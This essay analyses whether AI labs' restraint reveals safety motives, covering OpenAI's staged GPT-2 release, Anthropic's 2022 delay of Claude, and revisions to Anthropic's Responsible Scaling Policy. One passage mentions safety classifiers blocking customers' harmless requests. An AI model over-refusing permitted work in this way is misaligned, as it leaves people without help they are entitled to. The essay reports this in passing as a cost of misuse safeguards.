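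## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT, announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to release it. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue an opening line for a page or more. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model had beaten earlier records on several language benchmarks. It also acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water, and that only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics.

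OpenAI withheld the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights), along with the training data and training code. It published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

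OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only that a staged release would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI adopted a policy it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions and leaving time to study each one. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners who worked on AI and security.

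| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

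(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.)

When OpenAI released the full model, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan", but that plan dates from May. In February OpenAI had announced only that it was not releasing the trained model, and MIT Technology Review described the May policy as a revision of the lab's stance.

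Outsiders could check most of what OpenAI told them, including that a finished model existed. Partners had the full model from May, anyone could read roughly 250,000 samples of its output, and from November anyone could download the weights.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI had asked outside researchers to measure how convincing GPT-2's text was. In August it reported work by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. They found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

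In a later survey, the Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers recruited 125 people per treatment through Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested each size on a different date. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from differences between the groups of respondents, and 0.19 points is a small gap to base a release decision on.

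Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 articles were machine-written, it would catch 95 of those and wrongly flag 495 human articles.

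Over the nine months of the staged release, OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, only some discussion of its potential for spam and phishing. This could be because the model was harmless or because holding back the largest version worked, so it is weak evidence about whether the restraint was necessary.

### No condition for stopping

OpenAI never named a result that would have stopped the release. In August it planned to publish the full model "in a few months" and said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change this, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse. It wrote in the same post that the credibility research made it generally more cautious about releasing models, though it was releasing one twice the size of the last. In November it published the full model, although it said detection was not yet good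 enough to rely on. It had a reason to publish anyway, since researchers can build better detectors if they have the generator.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future. It quoted this in February 2019 and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of such concerns. But the charter set no trigger for publishing less and no penalty for failing to do so, and a company that wanted to keep its work secret for business reasons could have written the same sentence. OpenAI's only promise with a date was to discuss the strategy after six months. It kept that promise almost to the day, but a lab indifferent to safety could have done so just as easily.

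### The copies

Other groups soon had similar models. In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a generator of news articles built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2. Training it took two weeks and cost $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000.

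Zellers and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's. They found that the best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. If developers keep generators private, they argued, defenders have little recourse against an attacker who builds one anyway. They gave their models to researchers and planned a public release, though OpenAI noted in August that the large versions were not yet public.

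By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the startup AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator. OpenAI took this as evidence that labs could coordinate. It also meant that for six months OpenAI faced no pressure from rivals to abandon its restraint.

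That changed later in August, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling made the copy by adapting Grover's code. They estimated that it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They reasoned that if they could do this, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that publishing a generator would help people defend against it.

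OpenAI nevertheless withheld its full model for roughly ten more weeks. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and explained that it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. OpenAI did persist after a rival's release, but this cost it almost nothing because it had no customers who could leave for the Brown students' model. The delay also could not have prevented much misuse, since anyone who wanted such a model could download one. The delay fits OpenAI's claim that it was trying out a procedure, but it also fits a wish for publicity, since the staged release gave OpenAI four announcements instead of one.

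### What OpenAI gave up

GPT-2 would have earned very little in 2019. OpenAI imagined uses in writing assistants, chatbots and translation, but the model was too erratic for most of them. There was some demand, and by July Deep TabNine was using a system based on GPT-2 to complete programmers' code. But the replications put a rough ceiling on the full model's price, because a company that could train its own for $25,000 to $50,000, plus a few months of staff time, had no reason to pay OpenAI much more.

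OpenAI probably lost no revenue by delaying the release of GPT-2's weights, because if it hadn't worried about misuse, it would probably have published them for free, as it eventually did. It lost some goodwill among the researchers it recruits from, who value openness, but it kept the scientific credit because it still published the paper.

In the lab model from the first section, R was close to zero. Labs that cared even slightly about misuse would therefore pool with labs that cared only about attention and expected to get some, since both would hold back GPT-2.

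### Stunt or rehearsal

MIT Technology Review wrote in August 2019 that OpenAI had suddenly drawn public attention to itself, and that AI researchers disagreed over whether the lab had taken a smart precaution or staged a publicity stunt. One critic, in a post carried by Zeus News, noted that the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own blog post and thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage. In July 2026, Thickstun made the same charge in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* and traced it back to GPT-2. Thickstun argued that when OpenAI says its AI is dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful.

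OpenAI had reason to want to impress investors in 2019. In March, a month after announcing GPT-2, the former nonprofit set up a company that could pay investors a capped return, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. In the February post, OpenAI described GPT-2's text as being of "unprecedented quality" and ended by noting that it was hiring. These facts make it plausible that OpenAI withheld the full model for publicity. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investor with a billion dollars at stake can ask for a private demonstration instead of relying on headlines.

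A lab with real worries might also run a press campaign, since it would need other researchers' attention if it wanted to change how they publish. The critic who suspected orchestration agreed that the technology posed some risk, having trained networks to fabricate product reviews in 2015. OpenAI also did several things that a pure stunt would not have needed, such as admitting the model's failures in the announcement and paying for months of follow-up work that drew far less coverage.

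The more charitable reading is that OpenAI suspected GPT-2 might be fairly harmless but wanted to practice caution before it built later models, which it expected to be dangerous. OpenAI has since described its thinking in roughly these terms. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a company statement that OpenAI used to expect AI to become transformative in one sudden step. The statement says that practicing was therefore the only way to prepare, and that this led OpenAI to treat GPT-2 with "a level of caution disproportionate to [its] apparent power".

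If OpenAI was rehearsing for later, more dangerous models, its restraint would count as safety-motivated, because a lab with no concern about future harm would have no reason to rehearse. But this explanation is very hard to test, because we would expect a weak model, a small sacrifice and a lot of public discussion whether OpenAI wanted rehearsal or publicity.

The later statement doesn't settle the matter either. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed the company's account of it. By 2025 OpenAI was selling its models to the public, so it benefited from the idea that its earlier caution was excessive. thezvi objected that people who conclude OpenAI merely "looked silly" in 2019, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake, will respond too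 late when a model really is dangerous. Jack Clark, who helped write the February post, instead warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024), though he still supported the post's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

### What later conduct can reveal

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, as a paid service for which customers had to apply. It did not publish the weights. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News (2026) recalled that only a few companies and alumni of the startup incubator Y Combinator had access at first. This is weak evidence of how restricted access was, but it is consistent with the application process.

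A hosted service lets a company cut off abusive users and charge the others, so a lab worried about misuse and one seeking profit would both have chosen to offer GPT-3 that way. The choice therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had wanted to keep its models to itself all along. Its incentives had also changed by then, because withholding GPT-2 had protected almost no revenue, whereas withholding GPT-3's weights protected a business. If anything, the release of the full GPT-2 in November 2019, after Microsoft's investment, counts against secrecy as the original motive, but only slightly, because the Brown students had left little to keep secret.

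Later changes are even harder to interpret. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, although this was close to the harm it had cited in 2019. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement as it restructured into a for-profit. These facts fit a lab that never cared much, but they also fit one that learned from six years of evidence or changed its mind under commercial pressure. Of the seven people who wrote the February post, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei left to found Anthropic, and Brundage left later. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe for governments. Later conduct is good evidence of an earlier motive only if the same people are deciding under similar incentives, and by 2025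 both the people and the incentives at OpenAI had changed.

The staged release of GPT-2 should therefore change an observer's view of OpenAI's motives only a little. Suppose a lab worried about misuse would have run such a release with probability 0.6, and a lab that mainly wanted attention with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise an observer's probability that OpenAI was worried about misuse from 50% to 60%. The observer can be more confident about OpenAI's abilities. In 2019 it had staff who thought about misuse, could persuade outside researchers to study an unreleased model, and could keep to a release plan from May to November. A lab would need all of these abilities to hold back a dangerous and profitable model, but GPT-2 did not test whether OpenAI would give up the profit.

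## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, 2022

In 2022, three years after GPT-2, Anthropic trained a chatbot called Claude and held it back, though it might have been worth a great deal. Some of the people who held it back had worked on GPT-2. Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues had resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. The company had about 50 people when it trained Claude, and released it to the public only after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

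Anthropic seems to have first explained the decision publicly in *Core views on AI safety*, published on March 8, 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a 2024 profile for which Amodei gave a long interview, gives a later date than Anthropic does. It reports that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Both dates could be right if Anthropic kept training the model after the first version. Claude was released in March 2023, so the delay was nine months to a year by Anthropic's date and six to seven months by TIME's.

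| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring or summer 2022 | Trains the first Claude | |
| November 30, 2022 | | Launches ChatGPT |
| March 8, 2023 | Explains why it held Claude back | |
| March 14, 2023 | Releases Claude | Releases GPT-4 |

The stated reason also shifted somewhat. In 2023 Anthropic said that it generally tried not to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but the only reason it gave for holding back Claude itself was safety research. By 2024 TIME was reporting that Amodei had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026, in remarks quoted by NDTV, Amodei described waiting until "someone else did" and then concluding that the arms race had begun and Anthropic could release its model. These reasons are compatible, but they imply different points at which a lab would stop waiting.

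### CSET's case study

*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's October 2023 report on costly signals, makes the best-known argument that the delay revealed something about Anthropic. CSET argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. Anthropic gave up possible future revenue, which CSET classed as an installment cost. CSET said Anthropic aimed to promote good norms in the industry rather than to recover the money later through a larger market share.

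The classification is only partly right. An installment cost falls in the future whatever the sender does next, but Anthropic could have stopped losing sales at any time by releasing Claude. The description fits lost market position better, because if customers got used to ChatGPT in the meantime, the delay would go on hurting Anthropic's position for years, however aggressively it competed afterwards. The decision fits CSET's general definition of a costly signal even less well. That definition requires a penalty for backing down, and Anthropic had made no public promise about Claude in 2022 to back down from.

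It is also odd to call the delay a signal when the public didn't know about it. A company can't do much to spread a norm by following it in private. But the silence counts in Anthropic's favor on the question of motive, because the company got no publicity from its restraint for most of a year. It disclosed the delay six days before the launch, when the news that Claude had been well ahead of anything the public could use in 2022 was good advertising.

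CSET's claim about Anthropic's motive is the hardest to accept as it stands, because it holds only if a lab without Anthropic's safety concerns would probably have released Claude in 2022. That depends on what Anthropic expected to earn and whether it had a product to sell.

### What Anthropic gave up

TIME estimated that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars" but did not explain how it arrived at the figure. It also disclosed that its co-owner Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. In 2026, Amodei gave no number but called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He is better placed than anyone to know, but he also benefits if people believe the sacrifice was large.

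Both estimates were made with hindsight. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by early February 2023, but in the summer of 2022 nobody could have been confident that a chatbot would be so popular. Suppose Anthropic's managers had thought Claude had a one-in-ten chance of being a hit worth $5 billion and would otherwise earn $50 million. The expected value of releasing it would have been $545 million, about a ninth of the $5 billion that the delay would seem to have cost in hindsight. These figures are invented, but any honest estimate needs the same kind of correction. Even after that correction, the expected loss could have been very large for a company of 50 people.

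A second correction accounts for how much Anthropic could have sold. TIME describes it as the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the companies building frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of the time). It might have struggled to serve as many users as OpenAI did with Microsoft's help. But a small company can use an impressive demonstration to raise money, and Anthropic passed up that opportunity too.

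Anthropic's later success shows that holding back Claude in 2022 did not ruin the company, but it is little help in estimating how much the delay cost. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reported that the company's stock market debut in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion. Anthropic might have been worth even more if it had been first with a popular chatbot.

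Anthropic also benefited from waiting. Several of its early funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. They included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose firm FTX invested $500 million. These backers were less likely than ordinary investors to demand quick sales, and some probably liked the caution. In the lab model's terms, Anthropic had a reputational reward B even while the public knew nothing. TIME later found that many people in the AI safety community gave Amodei more credit than his rivals because he had withheld Claude.

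### Releasing after ChatGPT

Anthropic released Claude three and a half months after ChatGPT. This timing is consistent with a fear of starting a race, since the race had already begun by then.

The dates also fit a company that was simply following the market. ChatGPT showed that the public wanted chatbots and would forgive their mistakes, and it made investors eager to fund more of them. So after November 2022, releasing Claude was worth more to Anthropic and, by the company's own reasoning, did less harm. Either change alone might have been enough to prompt a release. FTX, a major backer, went bankrupt the same month, which gave Anthropic a good reason to show new investors a product. Early in 2023 the press reported that Google had invested about $300 million.

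The three and a half months between ChatGPT's release and Claude's are weak evidence of restraint. Google, with far more staff and computers, took until February 6, 2023 to announce its chatbot, Bard, so a small company that decided to compete as soon as ChatGPT came out might have needed until March anyway.

The months before ChatGPT are more informative. Anthropic did not know whether or when a rival would go first, so waiting for one to test the market would have meant risking the whole advantage of being early. A startup that cared only about money might still have taken that risk, but that would have been unusual.

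TIME also reports that Amodei worried about what Claude might do to the world, and that Anthropic kept it in-house for further safety testing. ChatGPT's launch gave no reason to worry less about Claude's effects. If this worry was a large part of the motive, Anthropic needed results from its own tests before releasing Claude, but *Core views on AI safety* mentions only the narrower gap between Claude and publicly available models.

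### Was Claude ready, and who knew about it?

The simplest commercial explanation is that Anthropic had a trained model in 2022 but not a product. Selling a chatbot also requires servers, billing, abuse filters and customer support, and a team of 50 would need time to build all that. TIME reports that the staff were in awe of Claude, which suggests that the model worked but doesn't show that the company could have served it to the public. But unreadiness doesn't explain why Anthropic tied the release to the state of the public competition. And if Anthropic had already decided to wait, it had less reason to hurry with the missing parts, so its lack of preparation in the autumn of 2022 could be a result of the restraint rather than its cause. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic never published the 2022 version. OpenAI, by contrast, let partners examine the full GPT-2 while holding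 it back.

A related objection is that Anthropic explained its decision only after ChatGPT had made it look expensive. In 2022 it named no condition for release that anyone could check later, and in March 2023 it was still only planning to make what it called "externally legible commitments" about developing more capable models. A lab that had simply been slow could have given the same explanation that Anthropic gave in *Core views on AI safety*. But companies rarely announce products they have decided not to release, and if Anthropic held Claude back to avoid a race, announcing it in 2022 would have defeated the purpose. We would therefore expect a late explanation whether Anthropic was concerned about safety or simply slow, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

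Some commentators have suggested that the delay did not slow the race, because people at OpenAI heard about Claude or saw a demonstration and OpenAI then hurried to build ChatGPT. No published evidence establishes this, and one proponent put the probability at only about 30%. If true, it would cast more doubt on whether the delay worked than on Anthropic's motive, unless Anthropic had shown Claude around to impress people. Amodei's claim that the world "gained a few months" is also hard to check, because it assumes that an earlier Claude would have set off the same frenzy that ChatGPT did, even though Anthropic was a much less well-known company.

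How strongly the decision indicates concern about a race depends on how close Claude was to being a product, as a rough likelihood ratio shows. If a lab worried about a race would have held Claude back with probability 0.6, and a lab with the same staff and funders but without that worry would have done so with probability 0.25, the ratio is 2.4. That would raise an observer's confidence that the lab was worried from 50% to about 71%. An observer who thinks Claude was far from being a product might raise the 0.25 to 0.4, which would lower the ratio to 1.5, no higher than for GPT-2.

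### The promise that may not have existed

Some people in AI safety circles say that Anthropic also told them privately that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Moskovitz reportedly believed this was explicit company policy. A writer who recalled discussing the matter with Amodei in late October 2022 came away with the impression that Anthropic would build the most capable models for its research but release only second-best ones, and would let others raise the standard first.

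If this recollection is accurate, it is some of the best evidence about the 2022 delay, because the conversation took place a month before ChatGPT's release. It would mean Anthropic had a reason for waiting before it knew the outcome. However, the writer published the recollection long afterwards, when the reason was already well known.

Anthropic employees have reportedly answered that the company never made such a commitment and that people mistook its priorities at the time for a promise. *Core views on AI safety* partly supports them. It expresses a wish not to accelerate capabilities but contains no promise to stay behind other labs.

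Whatever the understanding was, it did not last. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and by some measures it was the most capable system available to the public. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei said Anthropic's stated goal was "to stay on the frontier", and that it tried not to make too many promises and to keep those it made. In a long reply to a critic in October 2026, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argued that a company does far more to raise the industry's safety standards if it is at the frontier, and described this as part of a strategy Anthropic had held for many years.

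Critics see a broken promise, or at least a misunderstanding that Anthropic let stand because it reassured funders and recruits. Amodei may also have changed his mind after ChatGPT's release, when holding back no longer seemed to prevent anything. Outsiders can't tell which, because the assurance was given in conversation and there is no text to compare with what the company did. The assurance therefore scores badly as an advance commitment, even if Amodei was sincere.

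### OpenAI's testing of GPT-4

OpenAI was holding back its best model too. According to Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4 for six months. It released the model on March 14, 2023, so testing must have begun around September 2022. About halfway through, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model. By TIME's dates, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models from the public for about the same length of time and released them on the same day.

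OpenAI gave up much less by delaying GPT-4. Its customers had ChatGPT and no better alternative, so it could test GPT-4 for months without losing many of them, whereas Anthropic had nothing else on the market. Testing also made GPT-4 a better product, which any company would want. Anthropic's delay is therefore stronger evidence of concern, although OpenAI's testing may have done as much to reduce misuse. If the danger was a race, OpenAI's caution with GPT-4 mattered less than its decision to launch ChatGPT in the meantime. CSET made a similar comparison, and judged the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 a less successful attempt to signal responsibility than Anthropic's delay.

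Competition later put more pressure on testing. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's process said that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. One of them blamed the demand for the model. This suggests that OpenAI chose to spend much of those six months on GPT-4 and could have released it sooner, but also that the choice depended on having little competition.

### What the comparison cost Helen Toner

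Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, sat on OpenAI's board. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the *New York Times* in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met her to complain about the report a few weeks before the board fired him. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that the report seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He said he had reprimanded Toner and that the report was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how the public can understand the intentions of those developing AI. Senior OpenAI leaders later discussed whether to remove her from the board.

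The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a further allegation from the *New Yorker*. An unnamed source said Altman had falsely told some directors that others supported removing Toner. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

The report was only one cause of the crisis. Axios (2023) called it one source of tension, and Metz and colleagues describe more than a year of bickering, including a deadlock over who should fill empty board seats. Toner lost her seat after staff forced Altman's return, and her part in firing him explains that better than her writing does. The report itself led to a reprimand and the discussions about removing her.

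Altman had a point when he wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". A regulator could reasonably read a director's comparison as inside information, even if she wrote it in her other job. But his reaction shows that he thought outsiders' judgments of a lab's caution could affect its business. Toner's praise for Anthropic is more credible because she had reasons to keep quiet. Other directors who have seen what happened to her may decide not to publish such comparisons, which would leave people who know less to judge the labs.

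## Promises to pause made in advance, 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic explained in March 2023 why it had held back Claude, it was still planning its "externally legible commitments" about more capable models. It published them that September as the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which centered on a promise to pause. Outsiders could compare this promise with what Anthropic did, unlike the assurances that funders and recruits remembered from 2022, which nobody had written down. Anthropic revised the text several times and dropped the promise in February 2026.

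### How an early pledge can separate labs

Promising to pause before knowing what the pause will cost is a gamble, and it should appeal less to a lab that is indifferent to harm. Suppose signing a pledge immediately earns a lab goodwill worth 50, and there is a 20% chance that a later model will be dangerous enough to trigger the pause, which would cost 400 in lost revenue. As before, a concerned lab would give up 300 to avoid the harm and an indifferent lab would give up 20, so pausing would leave the concerned lab 100 worse off and the indifferent lab 380 worse off. If neither could back out, the concerned lab would sign because its expected loss of 20 is less than the 50 it gains in goodwill, while the indifferent lab would refuse because its expected loss is 76.

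Real labs can back out by breaking the pledge or rewriting it. What the pledge reveals then depends on the penalty for doing so.

| Penalty for backing out | Concerned lab | Indifferent lab | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Signs, later backs out | Signs, later backs out | Nothing |
| 150 | Signs, later pauses | Signs, later backs out | Each lab's type, but only once a dangerous model arrives |
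| 300 | Signs, later pauses | Does not sign | Each lab's type, as soon as it signs or refuses |

To bind a lab, a pledge to pause needs a clear trigger, an outside judge, a penalty, and limits on the lab's power to amend it. If the trigger is vague or the lab decides for itself whether a model has met it, a lab indifferent to safety can sign even a pledge with a penalty, expecting never to have to pause. If the lab can also amend the pledge whenever it likes, the only penalty is whatever embarrassment the amendment causes.

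### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level matches a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs that they could replicate on their own. By "catastrophic" it meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

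Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts improvements in method as well as computing power. The tests would give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model just below the warning threshold at one test would therefore have at most two-thirds (4/6) of the dangerous level's effective compute at the next.

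In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its commitments substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

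The trigger was fairly clear for autonomy, where Anthropic had listed the tasks and set a threshold of a 50% success rate. For misuse, it depended on a judgment about how much a model increased the risk. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and it named no penalty for breaking the promise. It could amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to hold the company accountable. It had to publish changes before they took effect, but it could still make changes that were convenient for it.

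In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some lapses, which are listed on its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. These admissions were only mildly embarrassing, but outsiders could hardly have discovered the lapses.

The same revision loosened the trigger. Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Failing the autonomy test would now lead to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or turn out too strict, which is plausible for tests written a year earlier. But the 50% success rate was the part of the old trigger that outsiders could have checked most easily.

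### Claude Opus 4 and the next safety level

In 2023 Anthropic also wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was meant to ensure that the company always knew what should make it stop next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force lacked the promised definition of ASL-4.

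An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close, and Obsolete found none. Anthropic did not mention dropping this requirement on its main page listing past versions, only in a marked-up PDF linked from that page.

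So Anthropic complied with its policy as it stood in 2025 but did not keep the promise it made in 2023. A lab that can replace a promise before having to act on it will rarely have to break one, so a clean record of compliance is weak evidence of its motives.

Anthropic made another amendment on May 14, about a week before it released Opus 4, narrowing what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, along with anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and protecting a model from one's own best engineers is very hard. But the company changed the standard just before it had to meet it, when it probably had a good idea whether it could.

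The safeguards are better evidence of concern. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, though it had not established that it did. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modeling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesize something like COVID. Anthropic tightened its security and added classifiers, AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with biological weapons.

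Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), described the effort behind its classifiers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Many departments had to cooperate to make the classifiers work, and staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the RSP.

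If he is right, the policy changed what Anthropic did, but that doesn't show what a less worried lab would have done. Any AI company would dread the lawsuits and headlines if a terrorist used its chatbot to make a virus, and some of Anthropic's rivals adopted similar classifiers. Anthropic (2026) later said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". Opus 4 still went on sale, so the company bore the expense of the safeguards without having to pause.

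### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic had already widened the exceptions once, in October 2024, to allow itself to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the required safeguards | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
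| 2.2, May 2025 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | If a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures | In any other situation |

The 2025 wording comes from the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards the company thinks the whole industry should adopt and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A highly capable model here means, for now, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

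Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A lab with a clear lead loses relatively little by waiting, so Anthropic's duty to delay ends just as it would start to lose more. Its promise about careful competitors is weak in a different way, since it requires strong evidence that every one of them is careful. Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is when outsiders would learn the most about Anthropic's motives from a decision to stop.

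Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The US government had shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels, since the research organization RAND had judged the strictest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

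Kaplan put the argument about competition more bluntly, telling TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This is the collective action problem in Gan's model, and someone who badly wants everyone to stop could truthfully say the same thing.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also felt that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. A lab that must shut down its main business if it finds a danger has a strong reason not to find it. In the model of pledges, a heavier penalty makes a promise more informative, but if the lab is also the judge, the penalty gives it more reason to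 judge in its own favor.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was much firmer. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote in a discussion there of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so in the policy. Another commenter said people had made career decisions based on the pledge.

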